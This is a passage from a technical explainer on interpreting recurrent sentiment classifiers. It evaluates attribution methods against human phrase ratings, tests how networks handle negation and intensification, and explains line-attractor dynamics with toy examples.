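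However, a fitted axis can miss what the readout uses. In the two-entry network, the vectors for "good" and "bad" are $(0, 0.9)$ and $(0, -0.9)$, so an axis fitted to them points along the second entry. With $U = I$, the context vector for "not good" is $(-0.6, 1.014)$. Along this axis, "not good" scores 1.01, higher than the 0.9 for "good", because the axis ignores the first entry, where the −0.6 lowers the network's output.

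A probe can also find sentiment that the readout ignores. When $w = (1, 1)$, moving the state along $(1, -1)$ doesn't change the output, but a probe can still use that direction. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrated the general problem with bidirectional LSTMs trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the networks saw only past-tense sentences in training, so tense could not help them. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from their last hidden states with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 80.4% for networks trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data.

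Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison, starting from random word vectors lowered the tense probe's accuracy from 74.6% to 63.0%. That experiment concerns grammar, but pretrained vectors could easily supply sentiment information too. Murdoch and colleagues' LSTM for SST also started from pretrained word vectors, which may separate "good" from "awful" before training on reviews begins.

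The directions in which hidden states vary most can also be a poor guide to the output. Schuessler and colleagues tried to reconstruct the output of networks trained to produce a rotating signal from the two directions of greatest variation. This worked almost perfectly for a network with small output weights ($R^2 = 0.99$) and failed for one with large output weights ($R^2 = 0.005$). Sentiment networks appear to be closer to the first case. According to *Reverse engineering recurrent networks*, two or three directions account for about 90% of the variation in the states of the Yelp LSTM, and the line along which sentiment evidence accumulates is aligned with the readout. A fitted axis may therefore resemble $w$, but this has to be checked for each network.

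The readout measures only what would affect the output if the text ended there. In the example, "not" scores zero because its vector lies exactly along $(1, -1)$, but the next word turns part of that vector into a negative score. A probe could detect "not" as soon as the network reads it. To see how much a fitted axis depends on directions the readout misses, one can subtract the axis's component along $w$ and test it again. Any remaining accuracy comes from information that the final layer would not use at that point, though later words may still cause it to affect the output.

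## Comparing the scores with human judgements

One way to test a method's phrase scores is to compare them with people's ratings of how positive the phrases are. One computes a score for each rated phrase from a trained network, then calculates a statistic for how well the scores and ratings agree. Simple baselines, such as adding up single-word weights, need the same test, because a method can agree with people fairly well without capturing anything about how words combine.

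### Obtaining ratings

Researchers usually take the phrases and their ratings from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The ratings are convenient but probably noisy, since only three people rated each phrase. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2016), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, note that rating scales typically need 15 to 20 responses per item, because people find it hard to stay consistent and often use only part of the scale. Socher and colleagues, who built the SST, found that their raters rarely chose the extreme values.

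Kiritchenko and Mohammad used best–worst scaling instead. They showed people four terms at a time and asked which was the most positive and which the most negative. A term's score is the proportion of times people chose it as most positive minus the proportion of times they chose it as most negative, so scores range from −1 to 1. "Severe" scored −0.833 and "did not harm" scored 0.194. Their list has 1,621 single words and 1,586 phrases that add modifiers such as "very" or "might". Ten people answered each question, and scores computed from random halves of the answers had a correlation of 0.98. *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared the two methods directly and found best–worst scaling more reliable.

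Unreliable ratings limit how closely any method's scores can match them. If two equally large groups of raters would produce scores with a correlation of 0.8, even a method that predicted the true average opinion perfectly would correlate with one group's scores at only about $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$. For the best–worst list, the limit is about 0.99. Kiritchenko and Mohammad estimated that the smallest difference in sentiment people can reliably perceive is 0.069. If two phrases differ by less than that, it hardly matters which one a method ranks higher.

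The best–worst list consists of everyday vocabulary, so it isn't tailored to film or restaurant reviews. Scores from a network trained on reviews could therefore differ from the list's for good reason.

### What each statistic rewards

Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line when plotted against the ratings. Rank correlation does the same after replacing every score and rating with its position in the ordering. Sign agreement is the share of phrases whose score and rating are on the same side of zero. The one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how well the scores separate the phrases that people call negative from those they call positive:

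$$D = \max_x \left[F_{neg}(x) - F_{pos}(x)\right].$$

Here $F_{neg}(x)$ is the fraction of negative phrases with scores of at most $x$, and $F_{pos}(x)$ is the same fraction for positive phrases. If one classifies phrases by whether their score is above the best threshold, the accuracies on the two groups average $(1 + D)/2$.

Suppose people rate "awful", "not good", "good" and "superb" at −2, −1, 1 and 2. Three invented methods get very different results:

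| Scores for the four phrases | Pearson | Rank | Sign agreement | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 1 |
| −1, −2, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 100% | 1 |
| −1, −0.5, 0.5, 20 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 100% | 1 |

The method in the top row has perfect Pearson and rank correlations, although it scores "awful" as positive. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so correlations don't reveal a misplaced zero point. Biases inside the recurrence can easily cause this error. The method in the middle row gets every sign right but confuses strong and mild sentiment. In the bottom row, a single extreme score lowers the Pearson correlation but leaves the rank correlation at 1. $D$ is the same for all three methods because some threshold separates the two groups in every case.

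The statistic should therefore match the claim. One needs sign agreement to show that a network treats "not good" as negative, and a correlation to show that it distinguishes "good" from "superb". Rank correlation is usually safer than linear correlation, because logits and slider positions may not be linearly related. Sign agreement cannot score neutral phrases, which make up most of the short phrases in SST, so one should report how many phrases it covers.

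### Word scores

Murdoch and colleagues began with single words. They compared each word's score with its weight in a bag-of-words logistic regression trained on the same kind of reviews, since people generally trust such weights when the classifier is accurate. The Pearson correlations over the words in the validation set were:

| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition (CD) | 0.76 | 0.52 |
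| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Occlusion | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.34 |

CD leads on SST, but cell decomposition leads on Yelp. The test therefore doesn't show that CD is generally better for single words.

The correlation also involves no human ratings, because the weights come from another model. On SST, both models started from the same pretrained word vectors, and this alone could raise the correlation. A correlation of 1 would be an odd goal, since an LSTM is meant to treat words differently from a model that counts them.

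Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, used human ratings instead. They trained an LSTM with ten hidden units on IMDB reviews and compared its word scores with AFINN, a list of words that people rated from −5 to +5. A word's overall score was the share of its occurrences that were among the five highest-scoring words in a review, minus the share that were among the five lowest. The correlation with AFINN was 0.65 for integrated gradients, 0.61 for gradient times input and 0.58 for layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer.

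These correlations are probably higher than they would be for the whole vocabulary. Oliva and Lago-Fernández sensibly left out rare words, but they also left out every word with an overall score between −0.25 and 0.25. Removing the middle of a distribution raises its correlation with any related measure. For example, if two normally distributed measures have a correlation of 0.40, keeping only the cases more than one standard deviation from the mean on one measure raises it to 0.57. The cutoff was also applied to each method's own scores, so the three correlations may come from different sets of words.

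The individual words are more informative than the correlations. With integrated gradients, the highest-scoring word was "7", probably because reviewers write "7/10", but its AFINN score is zero (neutral). "Predictable" was among the ten lowest-scoring words, although its AFINN score is also zero. "Save" was also among the ten lowest, perhaps because reviewers tell readers to save their money, but its AFINN score is +2. These three scores reduce the agreement with human ratings, but they seem to accurately describe what a network would learn from film reviews.

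### Phrases that contradict their review

A word test provides little evidence of whether a method can separate a phrase from its surroundings. To test this, Murdoch and colleagues searched SST for reviews containing a phrase whose human label was the opposite of the whole review's. The phrase had to make up between one third and two thirds of the review. One such review praises an actor's looks and acting, then complains that her choices are increasingly hard to understand. The table gives $D$ for each method and the accuracy at the best threshold, which is calculated from $D$.

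| Method | $D$ | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.74 | 87% |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 | 81% |
| Occlusion | 0.58 | 79% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 67% |
| Cell decomposition | 0 | 50% |

The test is demanding because the selected positive phrases all come from negative reviews and the selected negative phrases all come from positive ones. A method that gave each phrase the overall sentiment of its review would therefore get every label wrong. Cell decomposition came close to this, scoring negative phrases higher than positive ones. $D$ is one-sided, so it is 0 both for reversed scores and for scores unrelated to the labels.

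Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. Even if all the negative phrases also scored below zero, the proportions of the two groups below zero would differ by only 0.13, compared with 0.33 at the best threshold. For someone who reads a score below zero as negative sentiment, the method is therefore even less useful than its $D$ suggests.

The ranking also differs from the one for single words. Gradient times input was last on SST words but second here, while integrated gradients fell from second to fourth. CD did well on both tests, which is the best evidence in its favor. However, Murdoch and colleagues didn't include direct feed, which gives the network only the phrase. It is an obvious method to compare with CD here, because the rest of the review can't influence its scores and such influence lowers a method's result on this test.

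A similar test on Yelp used phrases of up to five words that contain a part with the opposite sentiment. In "used to be my favorite", the word "favorite" has a logistic regression weight in the 93rd percentile, yet the other methods consistently scored it as neutral or highly negative. Across the dataset, CD clearly separated positive parts from negative ones, while the other methods gave them nearly identical distributions. Since Yelp has no phrase ratings, an n-gram classifier chose and labeled the phrases. The result therefore shows that CD agrees with another model, and only indirectly that it agrees with people.

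### Correlations over all rated phrases

Jin and colleagues tested ordinary phrases as well as contradictory ones. They scored every phrase in the SST parse trees and calculated the Pearson correlation with the human ratings. For single words, they repeated the comparison with the weights of a bag-of-words classifier. The results for their LSTMs were:

| Method | SST phrases, against human ratings | SST words, against linear weights | Yelp words, against linear weights |
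|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) | 0.566 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Sampling and occlusion (SOC) | 0.565 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Direct feed | 0.559 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| GradSHAP | 0.540 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Corpus statistic | 0.496 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Occlusion | 0.490 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| CD | 0.473 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) | 0.186 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

GradSHAP is a variant of integrated gradients. The corpus statistic averages a phrase's effect over its real occurrences in the data, instead of using a language model to generate new contexts. It does very well for single words, which occur often, but many long phrases appear nowhere else in the data. For those, it has little to average and gives nearly the same result as plain occlusion.

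Direct feed almost ties with the two best methods. SCD explains 32.1% of the variance in the phrase ratings and direct feed 31.2%, a difference that another random seed might well reverse. On Yelp words, direct feed scores higher than both SCD and SOC, and it takes far less computation than either. On this evidence, anyone who only wants phrase scores that agree with human ratings has little reason to use a more elaborate method with an LSTM.

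A more elaborate method needs some other advantage over direct feed, and robustness is one candidate. On the LSTM that Jin and colleagues built to make direct feed fail, direct feed's phrase correlation was only 0.09, while SOC and SCD stayed above 0.55. With BERT, an attention-based model, direct feed's phrase correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.66 for SOC. But results from a sabotaged network and a different architecture are weak reasons to avoid direct feed for an ordinary LSTM.

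Direct feed can't explain an individual prediction because it gives a phrase the same score in every review, even when later words have erased the phrase from the network's state. Human phrase ratings can't show whether a method accounts for this, because the SST raters saw the phrases without their context. The comparison therefore favors methods that ignore context over CD, which reflects it.

Jin and colleagues' appendix provides some support for this explanation. When they averaged each word's scores over the 2,210 test sentences, CD's correlation for words rose from 0.62 to 0.70, so part of its disadvantage came from variation between contexts. The correlation for phrases barely changed, from 0.473 to 0.478, presumably because few long phrases occur more than once. We therefore can't use averaging to measure how much context contributes to CD's low phrase correlation.

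All these correlations also depend on the network. Direct feed is the network's classification of a fragment, so its agreement with people measures how well the network classifies fragments. Jin and colleagues' SST network classified 82% of sentences correctly, compared with 87.2% for Murdoch and colleagues' LSTM. A method that described the weaker network perfectly would reproduce its mistakes and so agree less with people. Correlations are therefore only comparable between methods applied to the same network. The difference between CD's word correlations on SST, 0.76 in one paper and 0.62 in the other, doesn't show that either result is wrong.

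### When the network has seen the ratings

Jin and colleagues trained their LSTM only on whole sentences and reserved the phrase ratings for testing. The model had to learn the sentiment of short phrases from the sentences that contained them, and its agreement with the ratings is evidence that it did.

In contrast, phrases made up about 93% of the training examples for Sun and Lu's two-class networks. These networks could learn directly that "good" is positive and that "not good" is negative, if the latter phrase was in the training set.

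The effect on the first-order scores is especially direct for single words. When a one-word phrase is a training example, the network's last hidden state is the unigram vector $g(x)$. Training then pushes $w^\top g(x) + b$ above zero for words that people rated positive and below zero for words they rated negative. If the resulting polarity scores agree with human ratings, this is mostly evidence that training worked, and much weaker evidence that n-gram vectors reveal sentiment a network has learned from complete reviews.

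Sun and Lu's choice of adjectives adds to the overlap. They considered only words that occurred more than three times as often in positive examples as in negative ones, or the reverse. They then used a separate sentiment tool to pick out 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives. Words that occur so much more often in one class are the easiest for a network to learn. Sun and Lu show the distributions of the resulting scores but don't report their correlation with human ratings.

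If a model is trained on phrases, the phrase ratings can't serve as independent evidence. Phrase training is still a reasonable way to build a better classifier, and it doesn't make the n-gram vectors wrong. The cleanest solution is to train on whole sentences, as Jin and colleagues did. If phrase training is necessary, one should remove every test phrase and its near-duplicates from the training data. Separating the training sentences from the test sentences isn't enough, because a phrase like "very good" can occur in both.

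Ratings from a different source, such as the best–worst list, are a useful check, but they don't fully solve the problem. Even if the raters are different, "good" is positive on both lists, and the network has still learned the word's label directly.

### Phrase length and the bag-of-words baseline

A single correlation over phrases of all lengths can hide a method's weaknesses. For a whole sentence, direct feed gives the network's normal output, and CD gives nearly the same score because no other words contribute. Differences between methods must therefore come from shorter phrases. Socher and colleagues found that most SST phrases of 20 or more words are full sentences, so including these long phrases makes the methods look more alike.

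Most short phrases are neutral, so their ratings vary little, which lowers the correlation even when a method's errors are no larger than for longer phrases. Suppose a method's scores equal the ratings plus random errors, and the correlation is 0.80. If the standard deviation of the ratings halves and the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.55. Reports should therefore give separate results for single words, pairs, longer phrases and full sentences, with the spread of the ratings in each group.

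The most useful baseline adds up the bag-of-words weights of the words in a phrase. It ignores interactions between words but may still do well. Socher and colleagues' network classified 80.7% of phrases correctly into five classes, while simple word-based features reached about 71%. The 71% is partly due to the many neutral phrases, but it shows how much of the agreement with human judgements a simple model could achieve.

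Neither Murdoch and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues report this baseline for their phrase tests, so we can't tell how much of SCD's 0.566 comes from capturing how words combine and how much from the sentiment of single words such as "awful". A sharper comparison would use only the phrases for which the sum of word weights has the wrong sign, because a method whose scores still agree with human judgements on those phrases must be using more than the separate words.

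Phrases from the same sentence also overlap. "Good", "very good" and "a very good film" share most of their sentiment, so thousands of phrases provide much less evidence than the same number of independent phrases would. One should estimate the uncertainty of a correlation by resampling whole sentences instead of single phrases.

### People's choice of explanation

People can also judge the explanations themselves. Jin and colleagues asked participants to rank colored phrase trees by how much each made them trust a BERT sentiment model. SOC ranked significantly higher than ACD and GradSHAP. This ranking matters to anyone who wants users to accept a model, but people can find an explanation convincing even if it is wrong.

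Recent evaluations measure both agreement with people and faithfulness, and different methods often score best on each. For example, *EvalxNLP* (2025) tests its benchmarking tool on an attention-based sentiment classifier, using film reviews in which people had marked the passages that justified the label. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for the input words, agreed most closely with the human markings, while DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, scored best on faithfulness.

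*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) extends the comparison from single words to interactions, using explanations that highlight separate words, pairs of interacting words or pairs of interacting spans. Span pairs did best on most measures and agreed well with human annotations. However, separate words did best on comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the highlighted text changes a prediction. The tasks were fact-checking and judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the results may not carry over to sentiment phrases.

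*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) gives an example of a good explanation that had low agreement with a human annotation. A language model checked the claim that Cairo is the capital of Egypt against a short Arabic text. The only evidence it cited was the words that name the capital, while the human annotator also marked a description of where Egypt is. The overlap score was 0.33, but masking the words the model cited changed its answer from "supports" to "not enough info".

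## Testing negation and intensification on word pairs

A controlled test adds a single modifier, such as "not" or "very", to an adjective and measures how the score changes. This shows how a network handles that one word, which a correlation with human ratings can't show because rated phrases differ in length, vocabulary and grammar all at once. "Not" should lower the score of "good" and raise the score of "bad", while "very" should do the opposite.

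The test needs both kinds of adjective. In a model that just adds up word scores, "not" changes every adjective's score by the same amount. If that amount is negative, a test on positive adjectives alone would suggest that the model understands negation. Let $\bar\Delta_{pos}$ and $\bar\Delta_{neg}$ be the average changes that "not" makes to positive and negative adjectives. One can split them into a common part and an opposing part:

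$$\text{common} = \tfrac12\left(\bar\Delta_{neg} + \bar\Delta_{pos}\right), \qquad \text{opposing} = \tfrac12\left(\bar\Delta_{neg} - \bar\Delta_{pos}\right).$$

The opposing part is always zero for an additive model and above zero for a model that has learned negation. For "very", it should be below zero.

### What negation does to human ratings

Human ratings poorly fit the simple rule that "not" flips a word's sign, making "not good" as negative as "good" is positive. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's best–worst list, which scores terms from −1 to 1, negators lowered positive words by 0.926 on average and raised negative words by 0.791. Of 265 negated positive words, 264 scored perceptibly lower than the word alone, and all 71 negated negative words scored higher. For "not" itself, the average changes were −0.959 and +0.735, which gives an opposing part of 0.847 and a common part of −0.112.

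The size of the change varied much more. "Easy", "good" and "better" have similar scores (0.598, 0.556 and 0.486), but "never easy" scored −0.112, "never good" −0.542 and "never better" +0.666. "Never better" is high praise, so a network that flips its score to negative has made a mistake.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014) had already tested such rules on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*. They collected 2,261 cases in which a negator joins directly to a phrase in the parse tree, and used 416 of them for testing. Each rule predicts the negated phrase's rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

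| Rule | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.280 |
| Reverse the sentiment | 0.148 |
| Shift towards the opposite side by a constant | 0.145 |
| Shift by a constant that depends on the negator and the phrase's polarity | 0.139 |
| Recursive neural network that processes the words | 0.110 |

An error of 0.148 is about three and a half positions on the raters' 25-position slider. A constant shift is only slightly more accurate than reversal. The network, which takes into account the words that follow the negator, improves accuracy much more. The boundary of negation is also vague, since "barely", "unlikely" and "superficial" shifted sentiment about as much as some negators did.

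A laboratory experiment had similar results. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) asked 78 people to rate phrases such as "really not good" on a scale between two opposite adjectives. "Not" moved the ratings towards the opposite adjective but never all the way. Feedback on their answers might have taught participants this pattern, but 55 new participants without such feedback produced it too.

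A network should therefore place "not good" below "good" but above "bad". Whether negation should also change the sign of the score depends on the words. "Severe" scores −0.833, so the average rise for "not" would put "not severe" at about −0.10, although strong words tend to shift more than average.

### The adjective test

Sun and Lu scored 73 positive adjectives, such as "nice" and "enjoyable", and 47 negative ones, such as "bad" and "tedious". They scored each adjective alone and then after "not", using models trained on two-class SST. They picked out the adjectives with TextBlob, a Python text-processing library, and each adjective was more than three times as common in one class as in the other.

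This selection makes the model very likely to score the single words correctly. In the attention models that Sun and Lu analyzed in 2020, each occurrence of a word in a positive text pushes its score up, and each occurrence in a negative text pushes it down. Recurrent networks learn from the same uneven counts, so "nice" on its own should score above zero.

The filter doesn't make the negated pairs easy in the same way, and it may make them harder for models scored by the context score, because "not" has to outweigh a strong adjective. The filter probably also removes some of the most useful test words, because an adjective that reviewers often negate occurs in both classes.

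Some of the word choices are also odd. The positive list includes "ecological" and "controversial", and the negative list includes "psychotic" and "vicious". It isn't obvious that "not psychotic" praises a film. Sun and Lu didn't collect human ratings for the pairs, so a score that fails to reverse under negation may not always be an error.

### Which models reversed the adjectives

Sun and Lu extracted vectors from trained GRUs and LSTMs. They also trained simplified recurrent models from scratch, which keep only the first-order terms of a GRU, LSTM or Elman network, and tested several other models. The table gives scores for "not" plus an adjective.

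| Model | Where the vectors come from | Score used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU and LSTM | Extracted from a trained network | N-gram | Generally reverse both kinds of adjective |
| Simplified GRU and LSTM | Simplified recurrent model | N-gram | Generally reverse both kinds |
| Simplified GRU with only the longest n-gram | Simplified recurrent model | N-gram | Captures negation |
| Simplified Elman | Simplified recurrent model | N-gram | Fails on negative adjectives |
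| Elman variant with a more flexible matrix | Simplified recurrent model | N-gram | Better on negative adjectives than the simplified Elman |
| Product of word matrices | The model itself | N-gram | Struggles with negative adjectives |
| Weighted sums of word vectors | The model itself | Context | Struggle with negative adjectives |
| Small Transformer | The model itself | Context | Struggles with negative adjectives |

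Sun and Lu present these results as box plots and describe them in general terms, without saying how many of the 120 adjectives changed sign.

The first row is the most relevant to reading a trained network. It shows that the extracted bigram vectors carry information about negation. The n-gram score leaves out what "good" itself contributes, so this result doesn't show that the network classifies "not good" as negative.

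An n-gram score can even hide the direction of a change. In the two-entry Elman network with $U = I$, "good" and "bad" score 0.9 and −0.9, while the bigram vectors for "not good" and "not bad" both score −0.49. "Not" therefore appears to reverse "good" but not "bad", which is the pattern Sun and Lu found in their simplified Elman model. Adding "not" to "bad" makes the phrase more negative, lowering the context score from −0.9 to −1.39, but the n-gram score rises from −0.9 to −0.49, as if "not" had weakened "bad". The direction of a change in the n-gram score is therefore meaningful only alongside the context score or the true output.

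The simplified GRU that uses only the longest n-gram avoids this problem because, for a two-word text, its bigram score is the model's entire output apart from the constant $b$. Its success is the clearest evidence that a GRU's first-order terms can represent negation, although the evidence comes from a model trained in this simplified form, not from an ordinary GRU.

The Elman variant helps to locate the Elman model's weakness. It has the same kind of word vector $g(x)$, but its matrix is

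$$A(x) = 0.25\,\mathrm{diag}[\tanh(Wx)]\,M + 0.5\,I,$$

where $W$ and $M$ are learned. Unlike the Elman matrix, this one contains a factor that can have opposite signs for "good" and "bad". The improvement suggests that the weakness lies in how the Elman model transforms "not", though the variant also has separate weights for $A$ and $g$, which may have helped.

The additive models were bound to fail on one kind of adjective because their opposing part is zero no matter how long they train. We can infer little from this failure about what they learned, but it shows that the test can detect a model without interactions.

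The Transformer's design does not force the same failure. Sun and Lu trained it from scratch on the same data and used the average of its output vectors. Their result applies to that small model and is not evidence about large pretrained ones.

Sun and Lu suggest that handling negation may be one reason for the higher accuracy of the GRU and LSTM models. One of their own results makes this less convincing, because the model that multiplies word matrices struggled with negated negative adjectives but still classified 85.6% of SST test sentences correctly, compared with 84.9% for the GRU.

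### Intensification

To test "very", Sun and Lu trained GRUs, LSTMs and simplified versions on the five-class SST ratings, which run from −2 to +2, because two classes can't distinguish "good" from "very good". In preliminary tests, all of these models did substantially worse on intensification than on negation.

They suspect that the training set has too few examples of "very", which occurs 1,729 times, compared with 4,601 for "not". That is possible, but 1,729 is not a small number. One could test this by removing examples of "not" until both words are equally common and checking whether negation becomes as weak as intensification.

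Intensification may also have a smaller effect than negation. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's ratings, degree adverbs changed the scores of positive words by 0.201 on average and those of negative words by 0.166, ignoring direction. Converted to Sun and Lu's scale, these changes are less than half a step between neighboring classes, whereas negation covers more than one and a half steps. A model trained on five coarse labels therefore gains much less from learning the smaller effect.

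The direction of the effect was inconsistent too. Among 435 phrases with positive words, the adverb perceptibly raised the score in 106 and lowered it in 212. This is partly because the group includes weakening adverbs such as "fairly" and "less", but even a single adverb could raise the score of one word and lower that of another. "Certainly" raised the score of "important" by about 0.21 and lowered that of "hope" by about 0.31. "Highly" was the only intensifier that consistently and significantly raised the scores of positive words. For negative words, "extremely" and "very very" significantly lowered the score. A test of "very" therefore needs human ratings for each pair even more than a test of "not" does.

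Sun and Lu obtained better results when they trained the models to classify from the average of the context vectors over all positions instead of from the last position, so that the label directly influenced more of the n-grams in each text. In the simplified GRU, "very" then generally strengthened an adjective's context score and "not" generally weakened it.

Sun and Lu take this as a sign that recurrent networks can capture both effects. But they used the new training only for the simplified models, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary GRU represents intensification. It doesn't explain the earlier weak results either, because the new training produced a different model.

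Here "not" is described as generally weakening context scores, whereas in the two-class test it generally reversed n-gram scores. Both could be true of the same model, because the context score includes the adjective's own contribution. Weakening is closer to what people report, although a model that only weakens adjectives would fall short of the human ratings for "not good".

### Interaction scores for negated phrases

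Murdoch and colleagues tested negation in an ordinary trained LSTM, using phrases that reviewers had written. They searched the SST training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that had a negation word at or near the beginning and positive or negative sentiment in the rest. Their list of negation words had eleven entries, including "not", "never", "lacks" and "nothing". They called a phrase a positive negation if the SST label for the whole phrase was positive, as for "isn't a bad film", and a negative negation if that label was negative, as for "isn't very interesting".

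Contextual decomposition (CD) gave each phrase an interaction score. This score is zero for any additive model, so a constant contribution from "not" can't produce a difference between positive and negative negations. The CD scores clearly separated the two groups. Both groups also lay at the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions in short phrases, so the LSTM's interactions were unusually strong in phrases with a negation word.

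Occlusion, which Murdoch and colleagues call "leave one out", did worse. Its scores for the two groups overlapped noticeably around zero, so it missed many negations. The hypothetical LSTM from the earlier comparison of methods suggests why. Occlusion counts the reversal in the scores of both words, so its interaction score for "not good" is

$$-0.63 - (-1.27) - (-0.63) = +1.27.$$

This has the wrong sign, whereas CD gives −1.27. If a real LSTM handles some negations by reversal and others by addition, occlusion's interaction scores would mix the two and be hard to interpret.

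The CD test is better evidence about a trained LSTM than the adjective test, because it isolates the interaction and uses natural phrases with both kinds of negation. But the phrases come from the network's training sentences, so the results could reflect either a general rule or memory of particular phrases. The selection also favors clear cases, because phrases that raters considered neutral are excluded from both kinds. Murdoch and colleagues show the separation only in a plot and don't compare CD with direct feed, which could produce interaction scores just as easily.

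### Building a fair test set

These experiments suggest a better procedure for testing modifier words.

1. Choose adjectives from a list with human ratings, without regard to how often they occur in each class of the training data. Include mild adjectives and ones that reviewers often negate. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's list has ratings for "not" with 45 positive words but only 14 negative ones, so the negative side needs new ratings.

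2. Hold out the pairs but keep the words. To test "not tedious", remove it and variants such as "isn't tedious" from the training data, but keep other examples of "not" and "tedious". Otherwise a model may succeed by remembering the pair. When Zhu and colleagues let their best shifting rule look up phrases that had already occurred in the training data, its error fell from 0.139 to 0.122.

3. Use equal numbers of positive and negative adjectives, and report the average change for each group. The opposing part then measures negation or intensification, and the common part measures the modifier's constant push.

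4. Put neutral control words in the place of "not" to see how much any extra word changes the score. In their 2020 paper, Sun and Lu called a word neutral if its counts in positive and negative texts, $f^+$ and $f^-$, differed by fewer than five and $(f^+ - f^-)/(f^+ + f^-)$ lay between −0.1 and 0.1. Modifier words can meet this criterion too, because they may occur equally often in both classes, so one has to remove them by hand. A meaningless placeholder isn't automatically neutral. Zuanazzi and colleagues used "###" where a modifier was absent, and participants responded more slowly to phrases with one modifier and a placeholder than to phrases with two modifiers.

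5. Score every model in the same way, with the context score of the whole pair, and give the network's true output next to it. N-gram scores can be reported as well, but not for some models and context scores for others.

6. Compare each change with the human change for the same pair, first in direction and then in size. Count a sign flip as correct only if people's ratings also change sign. To compare "very" with "not", match how often the two words occur in training and take into account that the human effect of "very" is smaller.

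## How modifier words change the reading of the next words

The tests on word pairs show that trained GRUs and LSTMs respond to "not", but they don't show what "not" does inside the network to change the effect of a later "good". The best explanation comes from work on networks trained on Yelp reviews. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* describes how such a network keeps a running estimate of sentiment. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then show how a modifier word changes what the following words add to that estimate. Both papers expand the network around states it visits while reading, whereas Sun and Lu derive their n-gram vectors from an expansion around the zero state.

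### Fixed points and the line attractor

A fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the network leaves unchanged when the input is neutral:

$$h^* = f(0, h^*).$$

The neutral input is a vector of zeros, which in the Yelp LSTM lies very close to the average of all the word vectors. Few states satisfy this equation exactly, so the search looks for states that barely move. It starts from a state that the network reached in a real review and uses gradient descent to reduce

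$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - f(0, h)\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of hidden entries. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks* accepts a state as a fixed point if $q$ is below $10^{-8}$, and reports about 500 of them for each type of network. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started their search from 10,000 visited states.

In a sentiment network, these points lie along a thin curve called a line attractor. One end corresponds to a very negative prediction and the other to a very positive one. A positive word moves the state towards the positive end, and neutral words leave it roughly where it is, so the position along the line is a running total of sentiment. A state that is off the line soon returns to it. When the LSTM started from a randomly chosen state that it had visited and received no further words, its state nearly stopped moving within a few steps.

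Near a fixed point, the first-order expansion is

$$h_t \approx h^* + J_{rec}\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J_{inp}\,x_t.$$

The recurrent Jacobian $J_{rec}$ contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old state, and the input Jacobian $J_{inp}$ contains those with respect to the word vector. For the Yelp LSTM, the error of a single step was around 10%, far below the 46.6% that Sun and Lu measured for their LSTM around zero. The two networks were trained on different reviews, so the choice of expansion point may explain only part of the difference. The errors still accumulate, and the linearized LSTM classified whole reviews much worse than the original did, although a linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse.

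This expansion cannot represent negation. "Good" contributes $J_{inp}\,x_{good}$ whatever word comes before it, so under this expansion the network only counts positive and negative words. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks* acknowledges this and speculates that an unknown mechanism handles pairs like "not bad".

### How "not" changes the input Jacobian

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo examined states away from the line attractor and found how modifier words change the effect of the words after them. "Not" pushes the state off the line into a region where the network has a different input Jacobian, so the same words have different effects until the state returns to the line.

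The input Jacobian is easy to read in their network because each word has its own input entry, so the matrix has one column for each of the 90,000 words in the vocabulary. The dot product of the column for "good" and the readout vector $w$ is approximately what "good" would add to the logit if it came next.

An invented network with two state entries shows the mechanism. Entry $a$ is the running total and entry $b$ holds the effect of modifiers:

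$$a_t = a_{t-1} + (1 - 2b_{t-1})\,s_t, \qquad b_t = 0.8\,b_{t-1} + m_t.$$

The input $s_t$ is +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for all other words. The input $m_t$ is 1 for "not", −0.5 for "extremely" and 0 otherwise. The readout vector is $w = (1, 0)$, so the output is $a$. Every state with $b = 0$ is a fixed point, and these states form the line.

"Good" adds 1 on the line. After "not", $b$ is 1, so "good" adds $1 - 2 = -1$. After "extremely", $b$ is −0.5, so "good" adds 2. The effects on "bad" have the opposite sign, so one stored number is enough to give "not" opposite effects on positive and negative words.

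"Not" leaves the output unchanged, because the readout does not depend on $b$. Its effect on later words fades with distance. With only neutral words in between, "good" adds −1 to the output if it is the first word after "not", −0.6 if it is the second, −0.28 if the third, −0.02 if the fourth and +0.18 if the fifth.

### A toy language with known rules

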